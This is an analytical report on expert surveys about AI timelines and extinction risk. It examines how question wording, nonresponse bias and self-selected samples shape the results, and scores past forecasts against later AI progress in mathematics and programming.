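| | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
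| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

If the format made no difference, people asked about the next 20 years should have given HLMI a chance of about 50 percent, because the first group put a 50 percent chance 20 years away. Their median answer was 30 percent, and it reached 50 percent only for the next 40 years. (The 40 was originally a mistake. AI Impacts meant to write 50 in an earlier survey and then kept the number so that the surveys would stay comparable.)

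The effect is just as clear for a single occupation. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median answer was a 50 percent chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those who gave dates, only about 15 percent said the chance would reach 50 percent in 2043 or later.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. To give a date for a 90 percent chance, respondents must imagine the milestone arriving at some point, which may make it seem more certain. When they are asked for a probability by a date only ten years away, it is easy to give a low number. Both effects would produce the pattern in the table, but neither is a reason to trust one format more.

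To combine answers given as years with answers given as probabilities, the team fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. In 2023, 875 people gave dates for HLMI and 837 gave probabilities, so the two groups had almost equal weight. The combined curve reaches 50 percent in 2047. The first group alone would have produced a date of 2040 and the second a date of 2057, so a different mix of formats could have moved the combined date by up to ten years.

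Fitting curves to the answers also adds some error. The team used a type of curve with only two adjustable numbers, which usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the 

fitted curve put the chance at 99.98 percent. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed.

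How the answers are averaged matters more, especially for full automation. Adamczewski found that many respondents gave full automation almost no chance of happening by 2100 and many others considered it nearly certain by then, so an averaged date is misleading.

Adamczewski proposes merging the answers about tasks and occupations and using the median curve instead of the mean, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. One reason for the proposal is that the HLMI date seems to have received far more coverage than the date for full automation, although AI Impacts gave both equal prominence. A single figure would stop writers from choosing the more dramatic one, but it would also hide the conflict between the answers, which is arguably the most important thing to know about them. Writers who quote 2047 for HLMI would do better to also quote 2116 for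 full automation.

### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2023, AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction. All three began "What probability do you put on", named a cause, and ended with "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version also had a deadline. The table shows the wording that differed, with results from Grace and colleagues.

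| Cause | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Respondents gave higher estimates for extinction through loss of control than for extinction through AI advances of any kind, on all three measures. The chance of the former can't be higher, because loss of control is only one way in which AI advances could destroy humanity. Terrorists could also use a perfectly obedient AI system to design a deadly virus.

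The doubled median exaggerates the difference, because so few people chose a number between 5 and 10. The means, which are a better guide, differ by 3.2 percentage points, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 1 percent of the time. The 2022 survey, with much smaller groups, had a similar difference (20.5 versus 15.7 percent).

One explanation is that a specific story can seem more likely than a general category that includes it, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. "Inability to control" suggests a particular way for things to go wrong, which "AI advances" may not. Respondents may also have read the second version as a conditional question, about how likely extinction would be if people were unable to control advanced AI. On that reading, a higher answer would be consistent. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

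Respondents gave lower probabilities on average when the question set a deadline of a century, as they should. The mean with the deadline was 89 percent of the mean without it, so respondents either expect most of the danger within a century or paid little attention to the deadline. The difference between the means is small enough to be due to chance, but the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent also fell, from 47 to 41 percent, and that drop is probably not due to chance.

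In its FAQ, AI Impacts infers from these results that the typical researcher puts the overall risk at 5 percent or more, since even the narrower questions had medians of at least 5 percent. That inference is reasonable, but by the same logic, the median of 10 percent for loss of control implies an overall risk of at least 10 percent, twice the median answer when AI Impacts asked about the overall risk directly. So "5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording" summarizes the medians better than "5 percent".

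### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

The largest wording effect in this field appeared among people who were not AI researchers. Ezra Karger and colleagues at FRI, who ran a forecasting tournament on existential risk in 2022, also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. The graduates' median estimates, given in percentages, were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

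In a follow-up survey, the team showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated each risk in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5 percent. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than 2 percent.

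The team changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. The estimates were close to the odds of a newborn becoming president, which suggests that many people had no firm number in mind and placed extinction next to an example that seemed about as unlikely. The percentage scale could have raised estimates, because someone who considers extinction unlikely but worth mentioning might choose 2 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

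If AI researchers' answers fell by the same factor as the public's answers about AI did, their median would drop from 5 percent to about 1 in 12 million, and few people would cite it as a reason for concern. Even a tenfold drop would bring it to 0.5 percent.

The effect may be smaller among researchers. In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an FRI employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it had probably influenced the tournament's experts less because most of them had already formed considered views on the subject. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for AI-caused extinction, so people can give very low estimates on a percentage scale. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their own respondents, but think expertise and training in mathematics may reduce it.

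In the FAQ, Grace gives further reasons to doubt that respondents who answered "5 percent" meant something tiny. A person whose true estimate is 0.0001 percent and who feels obliged to enter a whole number should write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or much more, and it would be odd if they also meant a minute fraction. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI have presumably come across other unlikely events, yet they give similar or slightly higher estimates.

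The first of these arguments works against careless rounding, but it assumes that respondents have a true estimate to round. The more serious worry is that they may have only a vague sense that extinction is possible, in which case the scale itself may determine the number they write. The argument about high answers is stronger, since it is hard to see how a percentage scale alone would lead someone to write 50. AI Impacts could easily settle much of this by giving a random part of its next sample the "1 in X" format and showing examples to half of that group.

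### Forecasting the panel instead of the future

In late 2025, a dispute over FRI's expert panel, LEAP, showed that survey teams can also make mistakes when reporting the answers. FRI had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" a slow, moderate or rapid scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress" at the end of 2030, but it first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the chance of that scenario.

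FRI asked such a roundabout question because nobody can measure objectively which of three long descriptions fits the world best, so nobody could check a direct forecast. If panelists vote in 2030 on which description fits best, FRI can compare each forecast with the vote. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, explained that this also lets FRI reward panelists for accuracy.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning the election.

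The two numbers would be the same only if all the panelists voted the same way. An expert who sees a 23 percent chance that every panelist will vote for "rapid", and a 77 percent chance that none will, should expect an average share of 0.23 × 100 + 0.77 × 0 = 23 percent. In practice, panelists will probably disagree. An expert who is certain of rapid progress, but expects a third of the panel to call it moderate, should answer 67 percent. Such disagreement pulls confident experts' answers toward the middle, so the published averages may make the panel look less sure than it is.

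Murphy at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that the question relied on the wisdom of the crowd. After further criticism, including from a writer who goes by titotal, FRI corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the results, by December 2, 2025. In the spring of 2026, FRI also asked panelists for timelines for a rapid-progress scenario, a question closer to an ordinary forecast.

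Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario set a high starting point, which would lead panelists to expect more progress than they otherwise would. That scenario included AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Murphy replied that "best matching" also covered futures with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

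FRI's correction doesn't settle this complaint, because it changed only how the report describes the answers. To find out whether the scenarios influenced panelists, FRI would have to show some of them a less ambitious set. Bouchard cited the gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation as evidence that wording can matter this much. Murphy agreed that wording can have this effect, but thought people could reasonably dispute that automating all tasks is the same as automating all occupations.

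### Do the AI Impacts questions invite alarm?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, which not every researcher takes for granted. Dietterich thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

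O'Donovan and colleagues object to the survey's whole "probabilistic, predictive and expert framing", which they think hides diversity and excludes other ideas of risk. They also mention that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

Grace replied to Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. According to the FAQ of October 2025, the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, even if the exact numbers are unreliable. Because governments have to act on some guess about the future, Grace would rather they used the guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. On the wording, the FAQ says that the team tested its questions on people who explained their thinking aloud, and that half of the respondents rated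 everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction.

The data don't support the criticism that assuming HLMI made researchers sound more alarmed. Of the four questions on extinction-level outcomes, only the one about five outcomes of HLMI included that assumption, so it should have produced the highest estimates if the criticism were right. Its mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9 percent, compared with 14 to 19 percent on the three extinction questions. This isn't a clean comparison, because respondents to the HLMI question had to divide 100 percent among the five outcomes.

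Few respondents seem to have rejected HLMI altogether. AI Impacts counted "never" as 100 million years, so a single such answer among the 875 people who gave dates would have raised the mean to more than 114,000 years. The mean for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, so none of them wrote "never". The mean for a 90 percent chance implies that about four did. Researchers who find the idea absurd may have skipped the survey, as Dietterich did, and a question that asks for a number of years doesn't encourage the answer "never". Still, if a large part of the sample had objected to the premise, more than a handful would probably have said so.

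The answers also allow a limited test of Van Erven's objection. Estimates were higher when the extinction question named a cause, loss of control, than when it named none. More detail might therefore make researchers sound more alarmed, although "inability to control" is far from a full account of how a catastrophe would happen.

Adamczewski's figures are relevant to the charge of hidden diversity because they show how widely the answers varied. The middle half of respondents put the chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048 at anywhere from 1 to 60 percent. Respondents who rated the eleven worrying scenarios could also add one of their own, and only 115 of 1,345 did. This option gave them some room to express other ideas of risk, though some may have skipped it because they were tired of the task after rating eleven scenarios.

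It is harder to tell whether the survey as a whole encourages alarmed answers. Comparing the versions of the extinction question can't settle this, because they all mention extinction. AI Impacts could get some evidence from its existing data by checking whether people who first rated the list of harms gave more pessimistic forecasts for HLMI than people who didn't see the list.

Grace concedes in the FAQ that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5 percent, since some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their written comments. Critics who say the headlines exaggerate researchers' beliefs have a good case on this point. AI Impacts could settle this by asking about extinction and disempowerment separately.

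## Who answers these surveys, and who is missing?

Most AI researchers who receive a survey invitation don't answer it. About 15 percent responded to the 2023 AI Impacts survey and less than 8 percent to the UCL survey. The people who answered may think differently from those who didn't, and no survey team has been able to check this directly. Many others, such as company engineers who don't write papers, never get an invitation.

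### Response rates

Survey teams count responses differently. The table gives the response rate each team reported and, where possible, the rate for finished questionnaires only. Approximate numbers of invitations are calculated from the reported rates.

| Survey | Invitations | What the team counted | Reported rate | Finished only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | Submitted forms | 31% | 31% |
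| 2019 governance survey | 3,030 | People who completed at least part | 17% | Not reported |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | About 4,300 | All respondents, finished or not | 17% | 12% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 18,459 | People who answered at least one question | 15% | 14% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | About 9,400 | People who completed at least the first question | 6.2% | 5% |
| UCL survey, 2024 | 99,516 | Questionnaires started | 7.6% | 5% |

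AI Impacts' 2022 survey had a higher response rate than its 2023 survey if unfinished questionnaires count, but a lower one if they don't. The order changes because 27 percent of respondents quit partway in 2022 and only 5 percent did in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues. The 2023 rate leaves out 1,607 email addresses that didn't work, and including them would lower it to just under 14 percent.

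The UCL survey had a response rate of 7.6 percent, but the results O'Donovan and colleagues published are based on 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of the authors they had invited. They left out unfinished questionnaires, and also a fifth of the finished ones, because those respondents had not ticked "yes" on the consent form.

In its FAQ, AI Impacts compares its 15 percent response rate with 4 percent for the UCL survey. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first figure includes anyone who answered at least one question, while the second includes only the responses that the UCL team analyzed. For finished questionnaires, the rates are about 14 and 5 percent. AI Impacts still had a much higher response rate, but it paid its respondents and the UCL team didn't.

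Michael and colleagues advertised their survey on Twitter, at a conference and on mailing lists, so it has no response rate in the usual sense. The 327 respondents were about 5 percent of the researchers who met the publication requirement, but nobody knows how many of the rest had heard of the survey.

Surveys of the same list of people can have very different response rates. Dreksler and colleagues used the list of authors that AI Impacts had used seven months earlier and offered the same $50 reward, but their response rate was less than half as high. Reminders may explain some of the difference. In 2022, AI Impacts had a response rate of 8 to 9 percent before it sent several reminders and about 17 percent afterwards. Some authors may also have been tired of surveys by 2024.

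AI Impacts defends its 15 percent response rate as normal or high for this kind of survey. It cites a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median rate of 26 percent but suggested that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people would get about 10 percent. This is a fair response to criticism of the team's recruiting, but it doesn't show that the results are accurate, because the views of the 85 percent who didn't respond are still unknown.

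### How much nonresponse could matter

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer hold different views from those who don't. Its size depends on the response rate and on how different the two groups are. With a response rate of 15 percent, the share of all invited researchers who hold an opinion is

0.15 × (share among respondents) + 0.85 × (share among non-respondents).

Suppose that 40 percent of respondents are "worried", meaning that they put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more. The real figure is close to this. The table shows what share of everyone invited would be worried under three assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

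| Non-respondents are | Worried share of everyone invited | Response rate of worried researchers | Response rate of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just as likely to be worried | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Half as likely to be worried | 23% | 26% | 12% |
| Never worried | 6% | 100% | 10% |

The last assumption is very unlikely, because every worried researcher who got the email would have had to answer it. The middle one is more plausible, because it requires worried researchers to have been a little more than twice as likely to respond as the others.

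If all the non-respondents were worried instead, the true share would be 91 percent. Without assumptions about non-respondents, the survey shows only that the share is between 6 and 91 percent. Inviting more people wouldn't narrow that range, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the error from who chooses to answer.

In the discussion of the 2023 results, reported in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a commenter called lilly wrote that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey, and that many medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates below 60 percent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond, their true share would be about 20 percent instead of 40. He thought even a twofold difference would be surprising, because the invitation described the survey as being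 about progress in AI. The largest differences in response rates between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold. A difference of that size between worried and unconcerned researchers would put the true share of worried researchers at 30 or 50 percent, depending on which group was more likely to respond.

Christiano's range seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about how people behave, not something the team measured. Lilly's main evidence for a large bias was also informal, since it came from conversations with two computer science professors about how worried their colleagues were.

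Christiano also pointed out that nonresponse distorts some comparisons less than it distorts the percentages. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond in both 2022 and 2023, the worried share would be too high in both years, but a large change between the years would probably still be real. A ranking of risks would probably still be accurate too, unless the people who decline rank them differently.

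### What AI Impacts did in 2023

Grace and colleagues tried to reduce nonresponse bias by getting more people to answer. As a trial, they first offered $50 to 5 percent of the people on their list and nothing to another 5 percent. The response rate was much higher in the paid group, so they offered everyone $50 to take the survey, which took a median of 16 minutes. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

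Paying respondents should help because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part, though it probably works less well on highly paid company staff. Raising the payment may not help. When lilly suggested paying $100 to a smaller sample, Grace replied that the team had tried that amount the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate".

The invitation was also vague, describing the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk or extinction. But it named some team members and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

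The team then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. They found these differences:

- People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- People with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee.
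- People in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee.

Grace and colleagues write in their abstract that "most groups responded at similar rates", which is a generous description of these figures, especially the one for industry. But a group's low response rate skews the overall result only if its members have different opinions from the other researchers. If industry researchers made up 18 percent of respondents but 28 percent of everyone invited, and were 10 percentage points less likely than the others to be worried, correcting the imbalance would lower the overall share who are worried by only one point. In the actual survey, the median answers to the extinction question were the same for industry and academia.

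AI Impacts argues that researchers would appear slightly more worried if the sample included a representative share of people who had studied in Asia, because those respondents expected advanced AI sooner and their median estimate of extinction risk was higher.

The team could also check whether people left when they saw the questions about extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. If 40 percent of the others were worried and none of these 492 were, the share among everyone who opened the survey would still be 34 percent. Among those who did start, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it.

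AI Impacts takes this as a sign that few people avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, since such people should also have quit when they reached those questions. The argument has some force, but people who have already spent ten minutes on a survey and will get $50 at the end have more reason to put up with questions they dislike than people deciding whether to open an email.

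### Opinions nobody observed

All of these checks rely on things the team could observe, such as a person's employer or whether they finished the survey. They can't show whether people who answered have different opinions from people who didn't. For example, two men of the same age at the same university, with the same number of citations, would look identical in the team's comparison. But one might take the survey because he finds the future of AI fascinating, while the other deletes the email because he thinks such forecasts are nonsense.

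Weighting the answers would have the same limitation. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used information on everyone it contacted, including their field, publications, citations, career length and previous involvement with AI, to estimate how likely each type of scientist was to respond. It then gave more weight to answers from types that rarely did.

In a simple example of weighting, a team invites 100 senior and 100 junior researchers, and 5 seniors and 15 juniors reply. Each senior who replied is counted as 20 people and each junior as about 7. If 2 of the seniors and 9 of the juniors are worried, the unweighted share is 55 percent, but the weighted share is 50 percent, because seniors now count for half of the total. The correction works if the 5 seniors who replied resemble the 95 who didn't. If those 5 replied because the subject worries them, weighting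 makes the problem worse by giving their answers more influence.

AI Impacts' best evidence against a large bias comes from asking respondents how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent said "a great deal", the answer one would expect from AI safety researchers. Even if all of them gave extinction at least a 10 percent chance, excluding them would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 47 to 41 percent. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median estimate of that risk was still 5 percent.

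This makes it very unlikely that a small group of committed people produced the 5 percent median. It is weaker evidence about researchers who declined because they think the subject is silly, since they are missing from every group of respondents, including those who had thought little about it.

In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as calls to slow AI down. AI Impacts suggests that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, though it thinks the true figure is lower. If it were 10 percent, and none of those people were worried, counting them would lower a worried share of 40 percent to about 37 percent. But the reasons given by 12 volunteers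 are very weak evidence of why thousands of others didn't reply.

AI Impacts could learn more about non-respondents from data it probably already has. Reminders roughly doubled the response rate in 2022, so about half of the respondents answered only after a reminder. If they were clearly less worried than those who answered without one, it would be reasonable to suspect that people who never answered were less worried still. AI Impacts could also contact a few hundred non-respondents personally and ask them only the extinction question.

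### The organization behind the survey

Critics also worry about who runs the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and Scientific American reports that the group has received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the funders of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. These connections could affect the results if the team wants a particular answer, or if researchers decide whether to take part based on who is asking.

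On the first point, AI Impacts says that it has little reason to please its funders because money for this work has been easy to find. It adds that much of the funding went to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce some on purpose. This is a plausible defense of the team's motives. The team has also published its questions and anonymized data, which is a better safeguard because critics can check them for problems. Critics could still object that people who care about extinction may choose different questions from people who don't.

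In 2022, AI Impacts tested survey invitations with different logos and affiliations. Some listed the University of Oxford, some listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning about AI, and some listed no affiliation. Response rates did not differ systematically between them.

That is reassuring, but similar response rates don't prove that the same kinds of people responded. A MIRI logo might attract some worried researchers and put off an equal number of skeptics, which would make the sample more worried without changing the rate. To rule this out, the team would have to compare the answers to each invitation. AI Impacts also makes a stronger argument, which is that respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was also 5 percent in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of the organization.

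### People who never get an invitation

Most of these surveys use lists of people who have published papers. This leaves out engineers who build and maintain AI systems and company researchers whose employers keep their work secret, and even a perfect response rate wouldn't fix that. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their 2019 survey may underrepresent industry researchers who focus on products. Michael and colleagues didn't need an invitation list, but they also reported only the answers of published authors. Among their industry respondents, 62 percent described their jobs as "publication-oriented", which is probably a higher share than in industry as a whole.

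Differences in response rates then widen the gap. For example, a company and a university might each have 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 200 at the company and 600 at the university published at a major conference last year. If a survey invites those who published, and 10 percent of the invited company researchers and 17 percent of the invited university researchers respond, it gets 20 answers from the company and 102 from the university. In the UCL survey, 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

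Researchers in China are also hard to reach. They made up 8 percent of the UCL respondents who named a country, fewer than the 11 percent from the UK, although China produces far more AI research than the UK. The questionnaire was only in English, and O'Donovan and colleagues point out that everyone they invited had published in English. Zhang and colleagues had so few respondents working in China that they left these respondents' ratings of the US and Chinese militaries out of the main results. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 3 percent of respondents were in China and 1 percent in India, compared with 9 percent and 5 percent of the members of the field's professional society. The team suspects that it relied too much on Twitter and its own contacts, though it also advertised on the Chinese app WeChat.

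Paying respondents in some countries can also be difficult. AI Impacts told invitees that those in some countries could only direct their reward to charity. Dreksler and colleagues used a separate payment service for respondents in China and Israel.

Many respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had studied in Asia, but some of them now work elsewhere, so they don't fill the gap in responses from researchers in China. Surveys of published authors are therefore weak evidence about whether researchers in China would support an international agreement.

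These gaps matter more as the most advanced work moves into companies. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that companies have an interest in secrecy, which could make it harder to hear from AI researchers. A researcher who has spent two years on an unreleased model may have no recent papers and so be missing from the next list of conference authors. That person may also know things about the latest systems that few published authors know. It isn't clear whether this knowledge would make them more or less worried, since they might have seen both alarming behavior and effective safeguards.

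Secrecy could also distort trends. If company researchers expect AGI sooner than others do, the average forecast will move later as they drop off the lists of authors, even if nobody changes their mind.

Signed statements reach some of the people who are missing from the surveys, but everyone who signs has chosen to do so.

### Audiences that select themselves

Müller and Bostrom's poll shows that a high response rate can be misleading. The group with the highest rate, 65 percent, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted in Oxford. Its respondents gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 24 percent. Of the 100 most cited AI authors, 29 percent responded, and they gave it an average of 8 percent. Members of the Greek AI association had the lowest response rate, at 10 percent, and the lowest estimate, at 6 percent.

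Müller and Bostrom report an overall average of 18 percent. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would have given an average of about 12 percent. The conference audience raised the result because its members were more worried and more of them replied.

A survey at Harvard University is an even clearer example. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both questionnaires gave a median probability of extinction between 40 and 60 percent and a mean of about 50 percent. The question was adapted from the AI Impacts survey, in which conference authors gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent in 2023.

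About 72 percent of the roughly 180 people in the room filled in the first questionnaire, nearly five times the response rate of the AI Impacts survey. But their answers can't be used to estimate what people at Harvard think, because most of the selection happened when people decided whether to come.

Selection may not explain the whole difference. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which may have raised their estimates. Respondents also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. Few respondents were researchers of any kind, and only 8 of the 89 described themselves as faculty or academic researchers.

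In the Harvard survey, 93 percent of the audience also agreed, before the talk, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed with an identically worded statement. The two groups differed in age and answered about two years apart, but a gap of more than 50 points is much easier to explain if people who already took the risk seriously were far more likely to attend the talk.

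## How much weight do researchers' forecasts deserve?

A survey of AI researchers can show what they believe, and it may also help predict what will happen. The researchers don't have to be right for the survey to show what they believe. A legislator who says that scientists regard extinction from AI as science fiction is wrong about the scientists, even if the danger turns out not to exist. Researchers' beliefs also affect which problems they study, which jobs they take and which laws they resist.

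The second purpose requires reasonably accurate forecasts. Enough time has passed since the first AI Impacts survey to check some of them. Researchers' forecasts were fairly accurate until early 2023. Since then, AI has mostly advanced faster than they expected, especially in mathematics.

### Tasks forecast in 2016

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities compared the median forecasts for 32 narrow tasks with what AI had publicly done by February 2023. The forecasts implied that about nine of the tasks would be feasible by then, and the researcher judged that ten were.

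The totals match partly because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Respondents had given eight of the tasks at least an even chance of being done by that time, but AI had done only four of them. The other four were folding laundry and playing three kinds of computer game. AI had also done six of the 24 tasks that respondents thought less likely than not, and five of those six involved language or code.

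The researcher also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The survey's medians scored 0.21. The score got worse when the researcher lengthened (0.26) or shortened (0.29) every forecast timeline by a factor of 1.5, so the forecasts were not clearly too early or too late overall.

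A score of 0.21 isn't impressive, though, because giving every task a 31 percent chance, the share that AI actually achieved, would also have scored 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). Respondents did know something about which tasks would come first, since randomly shuffling their dates among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31. But they were better at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve than which ones.

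The table shows four of these forecasts and one from 2023.

| Task | Survey | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players on new Angry Birds levels | 2016 | 2020 | No public success by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2016 | Early 2022 | No public success by February 2023 |
| Write a high school history essay that earns high marks | 2016 | 2023 | GPT-4 could probably do it in 2023 |
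| Write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | 2026 | AI could do it by February 2023 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | A mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

The first two errors are less certain than the last two. AI Impacts called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to. A success proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no lab tried very hard, which is plausible for Angry Birds.

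For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median date was exactly ten years away, which suggests that many respondents were guessing in round numbers. Those ten years ended in the summer of 2026, and the forecasts would have been about right if AI had done seven or eight of the 15 tasks by then. It had already done six by February 2023. It would be surprising if it had done only one or two more in the next three and a half years, so a new scoring would probably show that AI progressed faster than these forecasts predicted.

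### The error in mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude.

Three years earlier, AI Impacts' respondents had given AI an even chance of solving a problem of this kind within 27 years. In the December 2024 round, the median date was even later, about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

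A 50 percent chance by 2050 allows for an early success, but if the chance were the same every year, 50 percent over 27 years would mean only about 7 percent over the first three. Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, also gave AI a 7 percent chance of such a result by December 2027, and calls that estimate "woefully off".

The proof doesn't strictly meet the survey's definition. Grace and colleagues asked about AI that solves a problem "without more input from humans", but Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

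However, AI has also made progress on the problem with very little help. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in August, a software developer with no advanced training in mathematics gave an unreleased version of Claude a few plain words of instruction, and within a day and a half it had gone well beyond the best partial result people had achieved. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved another Millennium Prize problem in September, although formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. A forecast of 2050 now looks far too late, even on the strictest reading of the question.

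Mathematicians made this error too. In mid-October 2026, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that proving the hypothesis would take something beyond current AI, perhaps a combination of human and AI work by around 2050. Humans and AI proved it together five weeks later.

Some experts' forecasts were much closer. When LEAP panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, the figure was 81 percent for the top quartile of experts and 30 percent for the bottom quartile (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A median would have hidden how well the most optimistic quarter anticipated how mathematics would develop.

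### Other recent forecasts

LEAP's experts also underestimated progress in programming. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, they forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median forecast was 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the problems from one quarter of 2025, about five years ahead of the forecast.

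As a reader of the post pointed out, that set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the best earlier models had solved one each. A model that can solve a third of such problems would still, by bad luck, solve two or fewer out of 15 about one time in twelve. But Todd gives an even higher score of 53 percent for the end of 2025, so luck probably doesn't explain the error.

Todd compared this and other forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

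The research group Epoch AI helped analyze a different set of forecasts for 2025, made by 421 people who were mostly early in their careers and interested in AI. These forecasts had more mixed results. The table gives examples from these sources and from LEAP's spring 2026 survey.

| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
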